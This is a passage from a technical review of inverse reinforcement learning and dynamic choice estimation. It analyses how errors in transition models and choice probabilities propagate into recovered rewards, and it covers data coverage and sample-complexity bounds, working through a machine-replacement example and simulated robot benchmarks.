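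The simulations favour the method in one important way, because the analyst's model of the choice probabilities had exactly the same form as the one that generated the data. This made the estimate with the strictest requirement also the easiest to get right. The second target was also fairly easy, because the demonstrator rarely chose the action that was removed (only about 5 per cent of the time at the centre of the state space). The experiments show that the corrections work when the value estimates are imperfect, but don't test them with a badly fitted model of behaviour.

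van der Laan and colleagues also reanalyse two classic data sets. One contains 731 short illnesses among employed men in a 1987 American survey, with a daily choice of whether to work and whether to see a doctor. If the men could not see a doctor in the first three days, the estimated discounted number of visits would fall by 0.225, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251, at a daily discount factor of 0.90.

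The same analysis finds that the restriction raises the value of the men's behaviour by 0.383, with an interval from 0.310 to 0.455. This value counts only the reward and leaves out the private shocks, which include whatever made a visit worthwhile on a particular day, so the increase doesn't mean that patients' welfare improved. Once the shocks are included, someone who chooses optimally can't gain from having fewer options. The interval is still a reasonable measure of the sampling error in this value.

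The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the discount factor. When the anchor is working and not seeing a doctor, the estimated first-day reward for staying at home and seeing a doctor is $-1.56$ at a discount factor of 0.90, with an interval from $-1.99$ to $-1.13$. At 0.99, the estimate is $-0.40$, far outside that interval. Correcting for estimation error does not remove the error from assuming the wrong discount factor or anchor.

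### What a correction cannot supply

Sceptics can object that these methods help least where help is most needed, because the correction compares predictions with records and so can't repair a prediction about situations that the records don't contain. The records must include the states and actions that the question involves, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the demonstrator takes an action once in a thousand times and the analyst evaluates a rule that always takes it, the ratio $\mu/\pi$ gives each of those rare records a weight of 1,000, and a handful of them determines the estimate.

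The second data set in the reanalysis, for example, follows 2,104 American couples through annual choices between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate that removing sterilisation would change the discounted number of births by $-0.006$, with an interval from $-0.018$ to 0.006. But couples who chose sterilisation left the data at that point, so the estimate assumes that they would have gone on to behave like other couples with the same recorded characteristics, such as age, education and number of children. They may well have been more determined to avoid another birth, and these records can't be used to correct for that.

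The required rates can also be unattainable. If an analyst knows only that a function of $D$ continuous variables has two bounded derivatives, the best achievable error shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-2/(4+D)}$, by a standard result in statistics. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only with three or fewer variables. With ten variables, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes ten million times as much data. Applications with many variables therefore rely on the choice probabilities having some simpler structure that the estimator can find.

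Defenders of the correction can reply that, without it, the preliminary errors themselves have to shrink at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate, which flexible methods usually can't achieve. A transition model or a neural network will still give an answer where there are no data, but only by extrapolating, and often without warning. With the corrected estimator, poor overlap at least shows up as large weights and wide intervals.

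This reply is right about the comparison, but analysts can easily suppress the warning. They often limit the size of the weights by setting a floor on the estimated probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues use a floor of 0.001 in their first simulation and 0.02 in their second. The 0.02 floor did little harm there, but with truly rare actions a floor would narrow the interval while moving the estimate away from the truth. Analysts should report the largest weights alongside the interval.

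### Mixing demonstrations into the search

An analyst who can still act in the environment can also collect the missing data. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) starts from adversarial methods such as GAIL, which train the learner on one proposed reward after another. This training can be very inefficient. If the only reward lies at the end of one branch of a large tree of decisions, the learner may have to explore the whole tree to find it, and the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps.

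Ren and colleagues point out that the learner doesn't need the best policy for each proposed reward, only one that does as well as the demonstrator on average. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the total reward of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps under the reward $f$. After $T$ rounds, they bound the learner's shortfall under the true reward $r$ by

$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\bar\pi,r)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_\pi(T)}{T}+H\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_f(T)}{T},$$

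where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\bar\pi$ is a mixture of the learner's policies. $\mathrm{Reg}_\pi$ bounds how far the learner fell short of the demonstrator, added up over the proposed rewards. $\mathrm{Reg}_f$ measures how far the chosen rewards fell short of the best single choice in hindsight.

HyPE and HyPER keep the search near the demonstrator by mixing the demonstrator's data with the learner's own during training. HyPE, the model-free version, trains the $Q$ function on both sets of data. HyPER, the model-based version, trains the transition model on both, so the model learns from states the demonstrator visits as well as those the learner reaches. In 2024 experiments on simulated control tasks, both versions needed significantly fewer interactions than standard inverse RL. They also consistently outperformed IQ-Learn and FILTER, an earlier method that reduces exploration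 by restarting the learner from states in the demonstrations.

FILTER needs an environment that can start from any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot. Hybrid training avoids this requirement, but it has a serious limitation as a method of reward recovery, because the demonstrator only has to score higher than the learner under the proposed rewards, not be optimal under any of them. The bound guarantees a good policy, but the reward from any given round of training may be nothing like what the demonstrator wanted.

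### A transition model inside the discriminator

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, use a transition model to remove luck from the reward signal. They build on AIRL, which trains a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's. AIRL gives each step a score of $g(s,a) + \beta h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is the learned reward and $h$ is a learned shaping function. This score depends on the next state that happened to occur. Zhan and colleagues replace it with an average under the learned model:

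$$F(s,a) = g(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

With the right reward, the right transition model and $h$ equal to the value function, $F$ equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. When the machine owner keeps a good machine, the AIRL score with the same $g$ and $h$ is 0.18 if the machine stays good and $-1.26$ if it wears out, even though the owner's choice is the same. The averaged score is $-0.11$ in both cases, which is the log of 0.9, the probability of keeping a good machine.

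The discriminator compares $\exp F$ with the learner's probability of taking the action. In each round, the algorithm updates an ensemble of Gaussian transition models, trains the discriminator and improves the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. The share of simulated steps grows during training because the early models are poor.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with random noise in their movements. With ten demonstrations of a walking robot, their method scored 2,509, compared with 1,263 for GAIL, 1,170 for AIRL and 3,109 for the demonstrator. It used a tenth as many steps in the environment as GAIL and AIRL. With 1,000 demonstrations, DAC, an adversarial method without a transition model, did equally well. These scores measure the learner's behaviour, not the accuracy of the reward. In ablations, which remove one component at a time, much of the saving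 in data came from the simulated training steps, so the new reward formula explains only part of the method's advantage.

Their theory bounds the error in the reward by

$$\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,|S|\,\epsilon\,R_{\max},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\epsilon$ bounds the model's error in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities. For the two-state machine, a wear probability that is off by 0.05 gives a bound of 2.7, nearly as large as the biggest reward. With continuous states, as in the robot tests, $|S|$ is infinite and the bound says nothing.

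The bound also requires the model to be accurate in every state. Zhan and colleagues assume only that the model's error is small on average over the states in the data, but the bound covers the largest reward error in any state, and a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong in rare states. Even if the model is accurate everywhere, the bound guarantees only that for each reward compatible with the true dynamics, some nearby reward is compatible with the learned dynamics, and that may not be the reward that training finds.

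This bound is proportional to the model's error, with no second factor to shrink it. The method puts a transition model inside the reward but, unlike the orthogonal estimators, has no term that cancels the model's mistakes. On a simulated running robot without noise, it scored 6,510, while DAC scored 10,102 and the demonstrator 13,499. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their ensemble failed to capture the robot's more complicated dynamics and that its errors compounded from step to step.

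## How an error in the dynamics becomes an error in the reward

The standard objection to transition models is that their errors compound from step to step, as suspected in the running robot's model. Zeng and colleagues use the same word in their warning about rewards, but "compounding" can refer to three separate problems. First, a wrong transition model produces wrong long-run values, which the analyst then uses to compute the reward. Second, a method that simulates behaviour inside the model can drift further from reality with every simulated step. Third, a wrong reward, whatever its cause, can spoil later predictions. These problems grow with the horizon at different rates, and a method can have one without the others.

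### From transitions to values to rewards

Suppose an analyst uses the anchor inversion and knows the choice probabilities and the anchor rewards exactly. Only the transition model $\hat p$ is wrong, by at most $e$ in L1 distance:

$$\sum_{s'}\big|\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le e \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

A wear probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 gives an L1 error of 0.4, because the probability of staying good is also off by 0.2.

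The analyst solves the anchor equation with $\hat p$ and gets $\hat V$. Subtracting the true anchor equation removes all the known terms and leaves

$$\hat V(s)-V(s)=\beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a_s)\{\hat V(s')-V(s')\}+\beta\sum_{s'}\{\hat p(s'\mid s,a_s)-p(s'\mid s,a_s)\}V(s').$$

The last sum is the new error from one period. Since the errors in the probabilities add up to zero, adding a constant to $V$ doesn't change this sum. The analyst can therefore measure $V$ from the middle of its range, where it is never more than half of $\mathrm{span}(V)$ away, the span being the highest value minus the lowest. This makes the last sum at most $e\,\mathrm{span}(V)/2$. The other sum is an average of value errors, so it can't exceed the largest value error, $D$. Together these give

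$$D\le \beta D+\frac{\beta\, e\,\mathrm{span}(V)}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\beta\, e\,\mathrm{span}(V)}{2(1-\beta)}.$$

The recovered reward is $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\hat V(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$. Subtracting the true reward gives

$$\hat r-r=\{\hat V(s)-V(s)\}-\beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\{\hat V(s')-V(s')\}-\beta\sum_{s'}\{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\}V(s').$$

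These terms are at most $D$, $\beta D$ and $\beta e\,\mathrm{span}(V)/2$ in size. Adding them up and substituting the bound on $D$ gives

$$|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|\le\frac{\beta\, e\,\mathrm{span}(V)}{1-\beta}.$$

The factor $\beta/(1-\beta)$ is 9 when the discount factor $\beta$ is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. It appears because the same error can recur in every future period. These errors add up without compounding, because averaging over next states can't make an error larger.

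The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. It would reach the bound only if $\hat V$ were too high in one state and too low in every state the action leads to. If $\hat V$ is too high by the same amount everywhere, nearly all of the value error cancels when the analyst subtracts the discounted future value.

### The size of V

A second horizon factor can enter through $\mathrm{span}(V)$. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $R$, one state can be worth at most $R/(1-\beta)$ more than another, which is the discounted value of receiving $R$ extra in every period forever. The reward error can then be as large as $\beta e R/(1-\beta)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is $9{,}900\,eR$.

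Whether this happens depends on how long the advantage of being in a good state lasts. In the machine example, the owner of a worn machine can always get back to a good one with a single replacement. The span of $V$ is therefore only 1.61, and it would be the same under any discount factor if the replacement rates did not change. The general formula would allow a span as large as 24.9. By contrast, an incurable illness may affect a patient's rewards for life.

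In a related result, the horizon enters the error bound only by limiting the size of $V$. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour of a demonstrator who always takes a best action. They measure how far a reward in the true set can be from the nearest reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. If the analyst knows which actions the demonstrator takes, this distance is at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest value of the L1 error times the number of periods left. There is no further horizon factor because the nearest reward in the estimated set can use nearly the same $V$ as the true one. An analyst with an anchor doesn't have this freedom, because $\hat V$ has to satisfy the anchor equation under the wrong model.

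Both bounds require a reward that can vary with the action. Metelli and colleagues show that if the reward depends only on the state, an arbitrarily small error in the transitions can move the set of compatible rewards by a fixed amount. A similar problem arises with softmax demonstrators. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two actions. The first leads to state A with probability 0.52 and the second with probability 0.50, and both otherwise lead to state B. The demonstrator picks the first action 55 per cent of the time. If the actions have no rewards of their own, this preference must come from the extra 0.02 chance of reaching A, so A must be worth about 10 more than B (ignoring discounting). An analyst who estimates the first probability as 0.48 instead of 0.52 would conclude that B is worth about 10 more than A.

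### A machine with the wrong wear probability

Suppose the analyst of the two-state machine knows the replacement rates but has seen the owner keep a good machine only five times. The machine wore out in two of those cases, so the estimated wear probability is 0.4 instead of the true 0.2. With five observations, the estimate is 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time.

With replacement as the anchor, the error enters only in the last step:

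$$r(\text{good, keep})=-7.080-0.9\times[\,0.6\times(-6.974)+0.4\times(-8.584)\,]=-0.22.$$

The true reward is $-0.51$. The analyst thinks good machines wear out quickly, and so takes the owner's willingness to keep them as evidence that they are cheap to run. The general bound allows an error of 5.8, twenty times the actual error of 0.29, because it also covers mistakes about the anchor's consequences, which the analyst doesn't make here.

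If the analyst instead knows the running costs and wants to recover the cost of replacement, keeping becomes the anchor, and the wear probability affects the values too. The analyst computes the value of a good machine as $-7.60$ instead of $-6.97$, and recovers a reward of $-2.43$ for replacing a worn machine when the true reward is $-3$. The same mistake about wear now causes almost twice the error in the reward. The error could be much larger, but here a good machine soon wears out in the faulty model, and the model is right about what happens to a worn one. An analyst who can choose between anchors should therefore prefer one whose consequences are well known.

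The observed choices can't reveal the mistake. Putting the wrong reward and the wrong wear probability back into the soft Bellman equation gives

$$Q(\text{good, keep})=-0.223+0.9\times[\,0.6\times(-6.974)+0.4\times(-8.584)\,]=-7.080,$$

which is the value the analyst started with. The model still predicts that the owner replaces a good machine 10 per cent of the time and a worn one 50 per cent of the time. A perfect fit to a million choices would say nothing about whether the wear probability is right.

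The five transition records are also too few to help. Two failures in five are 1.7 times as likely under a wear probability of 0.4 as under the true 0.2, so the records favour the wrong model. Reducing the standard error of $r(\text{good, keep})$ to 0.03 would take about 400 observations of a good machine that the owner kept.

### Errors in the choice probabilities

The reward can be just as sensitive to errors in the choice probabilities. Suppose the analyst has the right wear probability but estimates that the owner replaces a good machine 12 per cent of the time instead of 10. With replacement as the anchor, the value of a good machine falls from $-6.97$ to $-8.80$, and the reward for keeping it falls from $-0.51$ to $-0.75$. This error distorts the reward almost as much as doubling the wear probability does. In general, by the same argument as before, an error of up to $\delta$ in the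 log choice probabilities can cause a reward error of up to $2\delta/(1-\beta)$.

This amplification comes partly from using an anchor. Instead of using one, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the demonstrator's visits. They prove that errors in the choice probabilities then affect the reward without a horizon factor. But replacing the true transitions with an approximation still changes the reward by up to $2\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the approximation error, multiplied by the largest possible size of the log choice probabilities.

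This makes the smallest-square reward easier to estimate, but Belomestny and colleagues describe it only as a representative of the compatible rewards, and it need not be the reward the demonstrator actually had.

### Errors that add up over a simulated run

The anchor inversion solves a set of equations without simulating anything. Methods like Offline ML-IRL instead simulate behaviour in the learned model, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction.

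*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof of how the errors add up. Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$ at each step when it starts from the right state. Suppose also that moving the starting state by some distance moves the prediction by at most $L$ times that distance. If the simulated state is already off by $E_k$ after $k$ steps, the next step can stretch this error to $L E_k$ and add a new error of $\epsilon$, so

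$$E_{k+1}\le L E_k+\epsilon,\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_K\le\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{K-1}).$$

When $L=1$, the error after fifty steps is at most $50\epsilon$. When $L=1.1$, the bound is over $1{,}100\epsilon$, and when $L=0.9$, it never exceeds $10\epsilon$. The error can grow exponentially only if the model pushes nearby states apart.

The predicted total reward is a sum over time steps, so if the state error grows in proportion to the number of steps, the error in the total reward grows with the square of that number. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, in which one-step transition errors can have a quadratic effect on the predicted total reward, while errors in the reward model add up only linearly.

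With a finite set of states, errors in the predicted probabilities accumulate less than in the worst of these cases. Each step adds at most $e$ to the L1 error in the distribution of states, and earlier errors can't grow and can even shrink. For example, if the owner never replaces a machine that starts out good, the probability that it is worn after one period is 0.2, and the faulty model predicts 0.4. After three periods the figures are 0.49 and 0.78, and after ten they are 0.89 and 0.99. The model predicts that the machine will wear out too soon, but the gap eventually shrinks because both probabilities approach 1.

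Experiments with learned simulators have found both patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models over increasingly long predictions. MoSim had relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially, while the other three models' errors changed less with the horizon. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. Low one-step error is therefore a poor guide to which model will do best over a long run.

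*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports severe compounding of errors in one-step models used to train policies on nine control tasks, with simulated runs of only one to five steps. A diffusion model that predicts the whole sequence at once avoids feeding its own predictions back in. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) keeps one-step predictions but uses an ensemble of 100 models, where earlier work used about five. It also adds layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside each network on a fixed scale. This limits how far a prediction can move at each step, so the error can grow at most linearly, though predictions within the limit can still be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

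This work measures predictions and policies, not recovered rewards, but the errors would affect those too. Offline ML-IRL adjusts the reward until the feature totals from simulated behaviour match the demonstrator's. In the machine example, the owner starts with a good machine and runs a worn one for 1.14 discounted periods on average. With the faulty wear probability and the same replacement rates, the simulated total is 1.85. The algorithm would lower the reward for running a worn machine until the totals agreed. If that were the only unknown reward, the algorithm would recover $-2.14$ instead of $-1.55$.

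In this case the mistake can be detected, because the fitted owner replaces 13 per cent of good machines and 64 per cent of worn ones, while the observed rates are 10 and 50 per cent. With only one free reward, the method can match the feature total but not both replacement rates. An analyst who uses a short list of features should therefore compare both the fitted choice probabilities and the feature totals with the data.

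### Using the wrong reward afterwards

If the reward is off by at most $\delta$, the values in a later prediction can be off by up to $\delta/(1-\beta)$, even with the right transition model. Combining this with the bound on the reward error gives two horizon factors, or three if the span of $V$ also grows with the horizon. The error reaches this combined bound only if all of these worst cases happen together, which is unlikely, and the errors in the reward and the model may instead cancel.

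The table shows the results for the machine example. The "cheaper replacement" columns give the owner's predicted behaviour if replacing a machine cost 2 instead of 3.

| Reward for keeping a good machine | Wear probability | Replaces good | Replaces worn | Replaces good, cheaper replacement | Replaces worn, cheaper replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.51 (true) | 0.2 (true) | 10% | 50% | 22% | 63% |
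| −0.22 (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 10% | 50% | 20% | 64% |
| −0.22 (wrong) | 0.2 (true) | 8% | 58% | 18% | 68% |

The wrong reward works quite well with the wrong transition model that produced it, even when the price of replacement changes. It works less well if the analyst corrects the wear probability but keeps the old reward. Analysts should therefore recover the reward again whenever they improve the transition model, and should publish any recovered reward with the model used to recover it. The errors in the reward and the model also can't be relied on to cancel when the dynamics themselves change.

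If the aim is a good policy rather than an accurate prediction, the direction of the error matters. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) considers an estimated reward that is never higher than the true one. Suppose some near-optimal policy also has values within $\epsilon$ of each other under the two rewards. Then a policy that is optimal under the estimated reward falls short of the true optimum by at most $\epsilon$ plus twice the near-optimal policy's own shortfall. If the estimate could exceed the true reward, one large overestimate in a rarely visited state could lead the planner there and ruin the policy, whereas an underestimate there would usually do no harm.

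Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward wherever they have few records. As in CLARE, this penalty makes the reward a biased measure of preferences.

### Model-free estimates have a horizon factor too

A model-free analyst estimates the average next value $\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ directly. Suppose this estimate is off by at most $u$ for every state and action. The derivation for transition models works again with $u$ in place of $e\,\mathrm{span}(V)/2$. The error in the values is at most $\beta u/(1-\beta)$, and the error in the reward is at most

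$$\frac{2\beta u}{1-\beta}.$$

Setting $u=e\,\mathrm{span}(V)/2$ gives exactly the earlier bound, so doing without a transition model doesn't remove the horizon factor. But it can make $u$ smaller. A transition model may be wrong about many details that hardly affect $V$, such as the colour of next year's machine, and those mistakes add to $e$ without adding to $u$.

Rawat and Rust give the corresponding bound for methods that minimise the Bellman error. The error in the value function is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\beta$. They cite Fujimoto and colleagues, who found that the Bellman error is a poor guide to the error in the values when the data are fixed.

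Rawat and Rust describe Nguyen's remedy for errors that shift all the values equally. Nguyen subtracts the Bellman error in one reference state from the error in every other state before squaring, so the fit concentrates on differences between states. Nguyen obtained more accurate decision rules this way.

These bounds use the largest error in any state, while a regression usually controls only the average error over the data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for average errors, where the factor becomes $\sqrt{\kappa}/(1-\beta)$ and $\kappa$ limits how much more often the demonstrator's future path visits a state than that state appears in the data. If the path leads to states that are rare in the data, a regression with a small average error can still produce large errors in the values.

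### Why the two approaches agree in a table

Model-based and model-free analysts got the same average next value in the earlier wear example, and without smoothing they will agree in any finite table. Let $N(s)$ be the number of records in which the demonstrator took the anchor action in state $s$, and let $M(s,s')$ be how many of these led to $s'$. Write $c(s)=r(s,a_s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ for the known part of the anchor equation. Least-squares temporal-difference estimation with a separate basis function for each state makes the temporal-difference errors in each state add up to zero:

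$$N(s)\{c(s)-V(s)\}+\beta\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,V(s')=0.$$

Dividing by $N(s)$ gives

$$V(s)=c(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}\frac{M(s,s')}{N(s)}\,V(s').$$

The fraction $M(s,s')/N(s)$ is the transition probability that a model-based analyst would get by counting. The model-free analyst never writes this fraction down but solves the same equations. The last step of the inversion also works the same way, so the model-free analyst gets the same wrong reward, $-0.22$, from the five observations of a good machine.

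Something similar holds when the analyst uses fewer basis functions than states. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of basis functions in the recorded states, with one row per record, and $\Phi'$ the same matrix for the next states. If $c$ contains the known terms for each record, the least-squares weights solve

$$(I-\beta F)\,\omega=(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top c,\qquad F=(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top\Phi'.$$

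$F$ comes from regressing next period's basis functions on this period's. It is a small transition model that predicts only the basis functions of the next state.

In practice, the approaches differ in what the analyst approximates with a smooth function, and therefore in the errors that result. Suppose a model-based analyst assumes that next year's mileage follows a normal distribution, but most buses drive a little and a few drive a lot. The predicted mean may be right, but if $V$ falls steeply at high mileage, the average of $V$ will be wrong. A direct regression on $V(s')$ avoids this mistake because it doesn't assume a distribution. But a regression with quadratic basis functions can't represent a sudden drop in $V$ at the mileage where a warranty ends, while a model-based analyst who knows the mileage distribution can solve for $V$ on a fine grid and find the drop. Which method is more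 accurate depends on whether the transitions or the values are easier to approximate, and the horizon factor is no reason to prefer either.

### How much data reward recovery needs

Every method is subject to lower bounds on the amount of data it needs, but these bounds apply to different versions of the problem. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as $n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of states. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits this as the first such result.

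Metelli and colleagues prove a stronger bound for recovering the whole set of compatible rewards. With $n$ states, $k$ actions and $H$ periods, any method that gets within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability $1-\delta$ needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\,n\,k}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+n\Big)$$

samples, even if the analyst can ask for an observation in any state. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies the requirement by eight.

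When there are many states, the formula grows with $n^2k$, the number of entries in a full transition table. This growth is expected because the set of compatible rewards contains one for every possible $V$, and recovering the whole set requires accurate averages of every function of the next state. An analyst with an anchor needs the average of only one function. The bound therefore doesn't show that recovering a single anchored reward is as hard as learning the whole transition model.

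With fixed records, the analyst can't choose where to observe. Zhao and colleagues show that recovering the whole set then takes at least on the order of $H^2 n\,C\min(n,k)/\epsilon^2$ recorded episodes in the hardest cases. $C$ measures how poorly the records cover the behaviour that the analyst wants to evaluate, and equals 1 when the two match. Their algorithm needs up to about $H^4n^2C/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the simulated firm with 15,552 states and two actions, the second formula is nearly 8,000 times the first even without the horizon terms, so the true requirement for problems with few actions remains uncertain. The algorithm needs fewer episodes if the analyst can narrow down the possible value functions beforehand, because the logarithm of the number of candidates then replaces one factor of $n$.

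Both results assume a demonstrator who always takes a best action, so the exact choice probabilities don't matter. For softmax demonstrators, Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds even when the transitions and the shaping function are fixed and only the choice probabilities are unknown, so a perfect simulator would not remove it. If the differences in value between actions have two bounded derivatives in $D$ continuous state variables, the typical reward error can't shrink faster than about $N^{-2/(4+D)}$, the rate that already limits estimates of the choice probabilities.

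Recovering a reward is much easier if we assume it depends on a short list of features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a reward with $d$ unknown weights and known dynamics. With $n$ demonstrated trajectories, the squared error in the weights, measured by how much they affect behaviour, is at least on the order of $d/n$, regardless of the number of states. A standard method achieves this rate when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the same method may need more data because its estimate partly mixes the demonstrator's luck with their preferences. Maximum likelihood may avoid needing this extra data, but its objective can have several peaks, and nobody yet knows whether any practical algorithm reaches the best possible rate.

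## What happens where the data are thin

A bus company could record a million decisions about low-mileage engines and still learn very little about the cost of running a high-mileage one. Sample-size bounds like that of Zhao and colleagues use a single constant to summarise coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that a question depends on. In practice, coverage can be excellent for some states and actions and absent for others, and different gaps affect different methods.

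### What the records have to cover

Every method needs data from the states the demonstrator visits, because the demonstrator's choices there are the only evidence about preferences. Kang and colleagues therefore define the problem only for states the demonstrator can reach, and call inference beyond them ill-posed. An analyst who uses an anchor action also needs to know what follows that action in each reachable state, because an error about this spreads to the other rewards.

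The analyst also needs records of what happens after the actions that the demonstrator usually rejects. A model-based analyst needs them to estimate transition probabilities, and a model-free analyst needs them to estimate the average future value. The more strongly the demonstrator avoids an action, the fewer of these records there are. Under the softmax rule, a demonstrator takes an action worth 5 less than the best one about once for every 150 times it takes the best. If the difference is 10, this falls to about once for every 22,000 times.

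Even unlimited records cannot determine the reward of an action the demonstrator never takes. Suppose the machine owner could also overhaul a worn machine but never does, because an overhaul is worth less than keeping or replacing the machine. Keeping and replacing are each worth $-9.28$ in the worn state. The reward for an overhaul must then be below $-3.00$ if an overhaul always makes the machine as good as new, but only below $-1.55$ if it never works.

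*Offline Inverse RL* formalises this reasoning for demonstrators who always take a best action. It defines an inner set of rewards that explain the behaviour under every transition model consistent with the records, and an outer set of rewards that explain it under at least one such model. Here the inner set contains overhaul rewards below $-3.00$, and the outer set extends up to $-1.55$. The true set of compatible rewards lies between the two, and the paper proves that no amount of data from the same behaviour can narrow the gap. An analyst can still accept a proposed reward that falls in the inner set and reject one that falls outside the outer set. The PIRLO algorithm shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one to allow for sampling error.

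Planning with the reward requires records of the states that a new policy would reach. The usual measure of this coverage is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the records. In the machine example, the owner spends 11 per cent of discounted time running a worn machine. An owner who never replaced anything would spend 64 per cent, so the records under-represent running a worn machine by a factor of about 5.6. If the records contained no worn machines in use, the coefficient would be infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that improvement would then be impossible without further assumptions.

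Offline ML-IRL, CLARE and OffSim each train a policy inside a learned model, so this last problem arises while they are still learning the reward or the policy. The policy can move away from the recorded data into situations where the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) calls this model exploitation. GLADIUS trains no policy, so the problem does not arise until someone plans with its reward.

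Games between firms require even broader data. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), records that cover both players' equilibrium strategies are not enough to learn the equilibrium, even in a two-player zero-sum game. The analyst also has to know what would happen if either player deviated, in order to check that neither would gain by it.

### Offline ML-IRL on three simulated robots

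The theorem of Zeng and colleagues requires the transition model to be accurate only where the demonstrator goes, and they ran experiments with data that covered those regions to varying degrees. They used three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called half-cheetah and a two-legged walker. For each robot, they trained the transition model on three data sets from D4RL, a public collection. The "medium" set contains a million transitions from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while a policy was learning, including its early failures. "Medium-expert" combines the medium set with records from an expert-level policy.

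The demonstrations were a separate set of 5,000 steps taken by a policy trained on the true reward. The table gives each learned policy's return, which is the total true reward it earned in the simulator, averaged over six runs with different random seeds. ValueDICE is a model-free method that matches the demonstrator's occupancy.

| Robot | Transition data | Offline ML-IRL | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Demonstrator |
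|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 3,046 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 2,888 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-replay | 9,237 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 437 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
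| Walker | Medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker | Medium-replay | 3,995 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 292 | 5,384 |
| Walker | Medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

On half-cheetah, Offline ML-IRL earned 92 per cent of the demonstrator's return with the medium-expert data, which cover the demonstrator's path best, and 63 per cent with the medium data. Extra demonstrations did not make up the difference. When the demonstrations increased from 1,000 steps to 10,000, the return with the medium data rose only from 7,690 to 7,706.

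Under the theory in *Offline Inverse RL*, the number of demonstrations required doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because a few are enough to show what a perfectly consistent demonstrator does in each state. The number of other records required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. The demonstration requirement is too optimistic for softmax demonstrators, because estimating their choice probabilities precisely takes many demonstrations.

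Medium-replay data also gave better results than medium data on half-cheetah and hopper, although they include much clumsier behaviour, which suggests that varied data may matter more than skilled behaviour for learning dynamics.

On hopper with medium data, Offline ML-IRL had the lowest return of the four methods. It trailed ValueDICE by 620, but its results varied so much between seeds that this gap could be chance. With 10,000 demonstration steps, the gap was 982 and ValueDICE's results were much more consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A method that learns a transition model from poorly matched records can evidently do worse than one that uses no model.

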